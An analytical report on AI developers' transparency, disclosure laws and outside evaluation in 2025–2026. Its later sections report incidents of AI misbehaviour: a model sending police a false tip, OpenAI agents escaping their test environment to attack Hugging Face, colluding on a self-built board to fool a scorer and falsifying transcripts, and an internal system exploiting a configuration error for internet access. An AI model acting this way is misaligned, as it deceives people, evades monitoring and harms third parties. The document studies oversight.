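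Companies are also more willing to publish what a model can do than what harm it might cause. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell the product, while a published risk could help an injured customer sue. In the earlier example, this would mean that companies with the worst news have the most to lose by disclosing it, which makes them even less likely to do so. Liability can also encourage disclosure, since a company that warned its customers is usually better placed in court than one that knew of a danger and kept quiet. All 13 companies publish their terms of use, which can help with a legal defence.

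### Whether secrecy pays for research

Some secrecy may benefit the public. Bostrom sets out an argument that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Once an idea exists, society gains most in the short run if everyone can use it for free. But a company that can't keep its ideas to itself earns little from them and may not pay for research into new ones. Suppose a new training method costs $100 million to find and would earn a company $150 million if rivals did not have it, but only $60 million if they could copy it at once. If the company had to publish the method, it would lose $40 million, so it would not do the research and nobody would get the method.

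Open research also has private rewards, which in this example would have to be worth at least $40 million. Bostrom lists several. Copying takes time and effort, so the originator has a head start even after publishing. Companies that do original research get better at understanding and using other people's. An idea can also raise the value of something else its originator owns. For example, a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore will profit from its own deposits even if every other mine copies the technique. A software firm can give away a program and sell advice on how to use it.

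Easier hiring may have been the strongest of these rewards in AI. Researchers, especially young and talented ones, like to publish because it builds their reputations, and in 2016 Bostrom thought this gave laboratories a selfish reason to be open. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Companies have since become more guarded about their main models. Perhaps the money at stake now outweighs the benefit to recruitment, or perhaps high pay compensates researchers for publishing less.

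Openness also saves money, because companies duplicate less research and don't have to negotiate over each other's patents. Bostrom concludes that there may be no general answer to whether requiring more openness would speed up research or slow it down. A slight slowdown could be worth accepting, because people could use what already exists sooner and more cheaply, but a large one probably would not be. A single laboratory that chooses to be open is less likely to slow research, since its rivals can still profit from their own secrets. But Bostrom cites an economic model in which, under some assumptions, one laboratory's openness reduces total research by crowding out commercial work.

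Schumpeter's argument applies to ideas that rivals could use, so it gives a company a reason to withhold its methods, and perhaps its plans, but little reason to hide an incident or a list of known failures. Hiding an accident may save a company money, but it does not reward the company for inventing anything. The argument applies partly to safety techniques that also make a model more capable.

### What AI companies publish

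The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed attempt to measure what AI companies make public. Researchers from several American universities published editions in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In 2025, 34 covered what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its use and effects. For instance, a company gets one point for naming its five largest sources of licensed data and another for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

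For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven did. The team wrote reports on six more companies from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each of the 1,300 answers separately, agreed on 89% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and additions raised the average score by almost 10 points. The scorers relied on what companies had published or submitted, so a high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, but not whether all of it was true.

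| Company | Main customers | Who wrote the report | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Both | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Both | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Businesses | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | Both | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Both | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Consumers | Company | 31 |
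| Alibaba | Both | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Both | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Both | Index team | 14 |

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into its models, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues infer from such differences that transparency depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, and less on industry-wide pressures. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but a company with a valuable secret or a pending lawsuit gives up more by disclosing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 overall. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

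The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Scores rose in 2024 partly because the team asked companies to submit reports, which led them to publish information they had not published before. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team changed the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised, often to a stricter standard. For example, a company could no longer earn a point by listing "text generation" as a capability of its language model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own summary, notes the change in criteria when it compares the two years.

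Most of the 17-point drop came from a change in which companies the index covered, and some of the rest came from the new indicators. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies with scores in both years fell by only five or six points on average, because large gains by IBM and Writer offset much of the decline elsewhere. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

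Some companies did become more secretive, however. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral's score dropped from 55 to 18. The team had scored Mistral on a model with public weights in 2024 but on one without them in 2025, when Mistral also did not write its own report. No change in the scoring can explain why OpenAI, which named Microsoft as its compute provider in 2024, named nobody in 2025, or why AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

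There seems to be no 2026 edition. In October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame still reported the 2025 results as the latest in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*. Those results cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have long since surpassed. In a more recent ranking, released in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers on safety, with a category for information sharing. No company got an A in any category, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, said the method did not suit its approach to developing models.

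The clearest pattern in the 2025 index is that companies selling mainly to businesses scored higher than those selling mainly to consumers. The four that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5, and the seven that do both averaged about 30. Wan and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the unravelling argument. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safety tests, and it often has staff who can understand the answers. Most chatbot users would not know how to use that information.

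All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score, but Google, Meta and OpenAI did too and averaged only 36, so that does not explain the gap. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may instead have less to hide from competitors. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and Writer gave a figure of $7 million to $8 million for its own, so a rival would gain little by copying them. Amazon offers the closest test of this explanation because it sells its models mainly to businesses but competes with the largest developers. Its score of 39 is much closer to Google's 41 than to Writer's 72, which suggests that having something worth copying matters more than who the customers are, though Amazon is only one company.

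## What reporting laws require and what they yield

Companies no longer decide entirely for themselves what to publish about their AI models, because three laws now require reports from frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, less than eight weeks before Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, so that model's history shows when each duty begins.

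### Mythos Preview under California law

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's revenue was well above that threshold, and Mythos Preview very probably exceeded the compute threshold.

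Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would not count as large, whatever model it was training. When it released a model, it would have to publish the languages the model supports and any restrictions on its use, but not an assessment of whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework must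 explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews the risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house.

SB 53 did not require Anthropic to tell the public that its staff had started using Mythos Preview on February 24. It did require the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses, so a model could be in use for almost three months before the office heard about it. The summaries do not have to name the model, and they are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot request one to see whether it covered Mythos Preview.

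Anthropic's duty to inform the public began on April 7, when it gave Mythos Preview to its partners. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The partners were using Mythos Preview for their own cybersecurity work, so this was presumably a deployment even though ordinary customers could not get the model. By that day, Anthropic had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators had been involved. A system card can serve as this report, and Anthropic could probably have met the requirement with far fewer than 240 pages.

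A company may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier.

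### What New York and the European Union add

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text from the New York State Senate copies much of SB 53 word for word. But it requires a developer's framework to describe its practices "in detail", and a developer needs the agreement of a new state office to report on internal use less often than every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

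The New York office can also write rules, including further reporting requirements. A bill introduced in May 2026 would go beyond disclosure by having the office set minimum standards for the frameworks. The bill was in committee that month, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

The EU's law covers many more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach the EU threshold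 in about 29 days, compared with 289 for the American one.

A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the EU's law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A developer that signs the safety chapter gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, before release, a report on each model that poses systemic risk. It has to publish summaries of these only if they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The EU therefore asks developers to give officials more safety information than California does, but the public may get less.

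| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | All general-purpose models; safety duties normally above 10²⁵ operations |
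| What the public gets | Safety framework; risk summaries at release | The same, with a more detailed framework | Training-data summary; safety summaries where necessary |
| What only officials get | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The same | Technical documentation; full safety framework and model report; incident reports |
| Time limit for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
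| What a company may withhold from the public | Trade secrets; details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Some detail about licensed data; sensitive parts of safety summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU's maximum penalty is the only one of the three that rises with a company's turnover. It would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

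All three laws are much weaker on government projects. Both American laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The AI Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that built a powerful model for its own armed forces would have little to report under any of these laws.

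### Which incidents a company must report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same four types of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to model weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model using deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

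A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody had been hurt. This gap is strange because a developer can't take back stolen weights, and the state could help most before anyone used them. The EU's Code is better because it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights, within five days.

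The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not count as a reportable incident in California or New York, because nobody was injured and the model deceived the police rather than Anthropic. If it had counted, the nine days Anthropic took to call the police after discovering the tip would have been within California's 15-day limit but well over New York's 72-hour limit.

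The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the company's systems from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a corporate blog post. A confidential report would have gone to the AI Office, not to Parliament, so his complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to file one. In California, a duty to report would probably have depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how strongly the episode indicated catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, usually with much better information than anyone who might challenge it.

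### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the public disclosures these laws require are due when a model is released. The EU, for instance, requires a training-data summary by the time a model goes on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. This timing works reasonably well if companies release their best models soon after finishing them, but in 2026 there were signs that they were no longer doing so.

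In August, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it was heavily using a system called "Model 2" for coding, other work as an agent, and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it often trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. SB 53 does not itself require a public report on a model that a company keeps internal.

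Axios published a more worrying account on November 24, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their products, and many employees no longer believed the public could safely have them. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

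The sources were anonymous, but some public evidence supports them on capabilities. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that an unreleased research version of Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems. On safety, OpenAI has acknowledged that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt to releases or training, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

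Keeping the models internal could well be safer, but the company would then never have to publish SB 53's report on each one. The public would have the company's general framework, and the Office of Emergency Services would have its quarterly summaries. The models would still pose risks. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model secret does not make it safe, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing.

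The EU's position on such models is less clear. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training ends. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only to build other models.

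Lawmakers could require the public report after a fixed period of extensive internal use, such as 30 days, if the company had not released the model by then. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant a report by March 26, the day Fortune broke the story, instead of April 7. The report could leave out details that would help an attacker, since SB 53 already allows such redactions. However, the rule would have to define "extensive", and companies often have many experimental versions of a model in use at once.

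### What developers have handed over so far

The EU's training-data summary is the clearest test of compliance, because anyone can look for it on a company's website. The requirement took effect in August 2025. In early 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summary from any leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They graded the five summaries they could find, mostly from open-source projects. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The other four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout.

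If small teams can write a good summary, the work involved can't be what stopped the largest companies from doing so. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were exploiting the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not yet enforce it. Fear of copyright lawsuits could also be a reason. Some older models legitimately lack summaries because providers have until August 2, 2027 to publish them for models that were on the EU market before the duty began, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025).

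The Commission acted within a month of getting its powers. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office also sent separate questions about safety and security to some of the most advanced developers. It called its letter a "simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, thought the letter was less simple than that, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that ignore a request or give misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of turnover.

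In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and it had not named the companies or announced any breach. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the requests whether the largest developers have complied. Even a company that had published nothing would not have been among the 30 if it was talking to the AI Office. The EU has so far disclosed little about how it is enforcing its transparency rules, though regulators often keep the early stages of an investigation confidential.

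California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. OpenAI's summary lists only broad sources, such as publicly available internet data, licensed datasets, user data and synthetic data, according to Orr (2026) in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. Authors can't learn from it whether OpenAI used their books. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI asked an appeals court on November 18 to reverse that decision, and the court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

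### A voluntary questionnaire for the rest of the world

Most countries have no comparable law. The nearest thing to an international system comes from the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework to go with it. Organisations answer a seven-part questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

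At the launch, thirteen companies pledged to take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and seven Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not among them. Twenty organisations had answered by the time the OECD analysed the first round in *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025).

Asking everyone the same questions makes the answers easier to compare, and a company in a country without any AI law can still take part. But answering is voluntary, and there is no fine for a vague or false answer. The questions mostly concern an organisation's general practices, so a reader would learn little from the answers about a particular unreleased model. The companies that volunteer probably also have less to hide than those that don't.

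### What older disclosure rules achieved

It is too early to measure what the AI laws have done for safety, but clinical trials offer a longer record. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

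The most likely explanation is that the later researchers had to register their main outcome on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, before they had results. That makes it harder to switch outcomes afterwards, as drug companies did in some of the antidepressant trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor a change in the use of placebos explained the difference. But ordinary care for heart disease also improved over those decades, which would make it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so registration may not be the only cause.

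Getting researchers to report the results has been harder. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them within the one-year limit and for 64% in total. The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone. Industry sponsors complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, so companies hiding unfavorable results do not account for all the failures.

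DeVito and colleagues could identify missing results by checking the registry, which serves the same purpose as the FDA's list of antidepressant trials but is public. Anyone can likewise identify missing training-data summaries in the EU, because released models are public, but nobody outside government can identify missing summaries of internal use under SB 53. From January 2027, California will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated. A public register of each frontier model in extensive internal use would fix much of this, even if each entry gave only a code number, the date of first use and the date of the last risk assessment. It would reveal little about how any model works, though the dates would give rivals some idea of a company's pace.

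The restaurant hygiene grades that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998 are the classic case of disclosure that people can use. Each restaurant has to display an A, B or C in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hygiene scores rose, restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%.

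The evidence for the last of these findings, that the grades prevented illness, is now weak. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data and found the same apparent fall in illness in southern counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. The grades may still have affected where people ate and how restaurants behaved.

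In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil explain why some disclosure rules work better than others. People have to understand the information and change what they do because of it, and the organisation that disclosed it has to notice the change and improve in response. When a restaurant posts its hygiene grade in the window, for example, diners can read it at a glance and eat elsewhere if it is poor, and the owner will soon see the empty tables. If any of these steps fails, publishing the information may achieve very little.

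Most people won't read a 240-page safety report on a frontier model. A bigger problem is that someone who might die in an attack that a model made easier may not be a customer of the company, and can't avoid the risk by choosing another chatbot. Pressure on the company has to come from people acting on the public's behalf, such as business customers, insurers, journalists, legislators and regulators. They can understand a detailed report, but they may not care about the same risks as the public. A bank choosing a model will probably care more about leaks of its own data than about biological weapons.

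Under SB 53, the developer chooses the tests, carries out the assessment and writes the summary, whereas a county inspector grades a restaurant and the owner only has to display the result. Illinois has gone further with a law that will require yearly outside audits from 2028.

### The objection that reports become paperwork

Orr argues that more detailed rules about training data may still fail to make companies accountable. A list of a dataset's contents reveals little about why the company chose them, what it rejected or who objected. Developers make these decisions bit by bit but later describe them as an orderly sequence, which makes contestable choices look inevitable. Orr borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for statements like OpenAI's. The idea is close to Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency.

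Reporting can even do harm if it creates false confidence. A legislator who sees that every large developer has published a framework may conclude that the problem is under control and move on. Writing reports also takes time away from testing, because companies have a limited number of people who understand these risks, though this can't be much of a burden for a company with billions in revenue.

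A published claim can have legal consequences that a private one lacks. Before SB 53, a company that promised to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons could quietly drop the promise. Now it faces a penalty if it doesn't follow its framework, and the law protects certain employees who report a violation to the Attorney General. Even a dull document can be useful to someone who knows that part of it is false. The summaries for Apertus and SmolLM suggest that developers can choose to be more specific, so a regulator could reject vague answers like OpenAI's and use those summaries as the standard.

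This reply works only for specific promises. A developer can hardly break a promise of "appropriate" testing, but it can break a promise to finish a named test before anyone uses a model. SB 53 therefore gives cautious developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's requirement for detail should help somewhat. Minimum standards like those in the May 2026 bill would help more, because a company could no longer lower its legal risk by promising less.

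## What outside evaluators and employees can reveal

Outsiders can rarely tell what a company left out of its own safety report. Employees sometimes can, as can evaluators who have seen the underlying evidence, but both have usually promised to keep much of what they see confidential.

### How an outside evaluation runs

A company normally chooses its own evaluator. One of the busiest is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

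Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because one that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be gentle. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. That seems right, but few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of them will have friends in the industry.

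The company and the evaluators then agree on a contract that sets which questions the evaluators may ask, what period they may examine and what they may publish. A narrow contract is probably the least visible way to limit what the public learns, because omitting a question doesn't leave a blacked-out line in the report. Some contracts also forbid evaluators to publish confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters, which saw one.

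The company also controls access. In a pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they still found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

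During testing, evaluators depend on the company for records, may not know whether they have the complete set, and can run out of time. The company then reads a draft. This review is useful because evaluators make mistakes and may not realise that a detail would help an attacker. But the company can also ask for softer wording, and a detail it considers a trade secret may be what a reader needs to judge a risk.

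The public version of an evaluation can be much less detailed than the private one. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose any removals.

### The negotiations of October 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer and has access to its non-public systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

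In private talks, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, according to two people who described the discussions to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would pass proprietary information to rivals. They were considering having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, though Reuters had only one source for that.

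Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Evaluators did not have that right in the monitoring pilot that summer.

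Neither reply flatly denies that the companies asked for control. The company's lawyers may have started from their usual confidentiality terms, which Reuters notes are common in the technology industry, before anyone reconciled them with what the chief executives had promised.

Anthropic announced much better terms on October 15. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

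Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. The evaluators aren't allowed to pass it on to others at METR, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets, but it also prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's reasoning against the evidence.

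Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is in the highest of the company's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom some bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report, whereas Anthropic could presumably end its arrangement with METR, though doing so would cause some embarrassment. That embarrassment may be considerable while Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public, but it would be unwise to rely on that deterrent lasting.

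### The review of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how these steps work in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up themselves. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

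OpenAI decided what the three reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood, would investigate. It gave them seven questions about the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but had to rely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for why the safeguards had failed. OpenAI had hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the reviewers did not see OpenAI's 37-page report before it came out on August 26, the same day as their own 91-page report.

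The review was originally planned for two days on site. It grew to six days over three visits because the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts, and the reviewers learned that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the agents' messages, was an agent's name. Until then, they had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and their report might have included that mistake if they had stopped after two days.

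OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it made several cuts:

- The private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others.
- It removed some numbers to protect intellectual property, including detail about the length of the transcripts.
- It had part of one agent's name replaced.

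The reviewers also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say the report marks everything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

The limit on quotations is more serious than the missing numbers. Wijk and colleagues explain the agents' attacks partly from the agents' own reasoning, and readers who see only a paraphrase must trust the reviewers' interpretation. The edits to emphasis and tone are harder to assess because readers cannot compare the drafts. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

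Even perfect access would not have given the reviewers a perfect record. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. The reviewers also had far too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

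### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

On October 20, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims the company did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of the company's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk.

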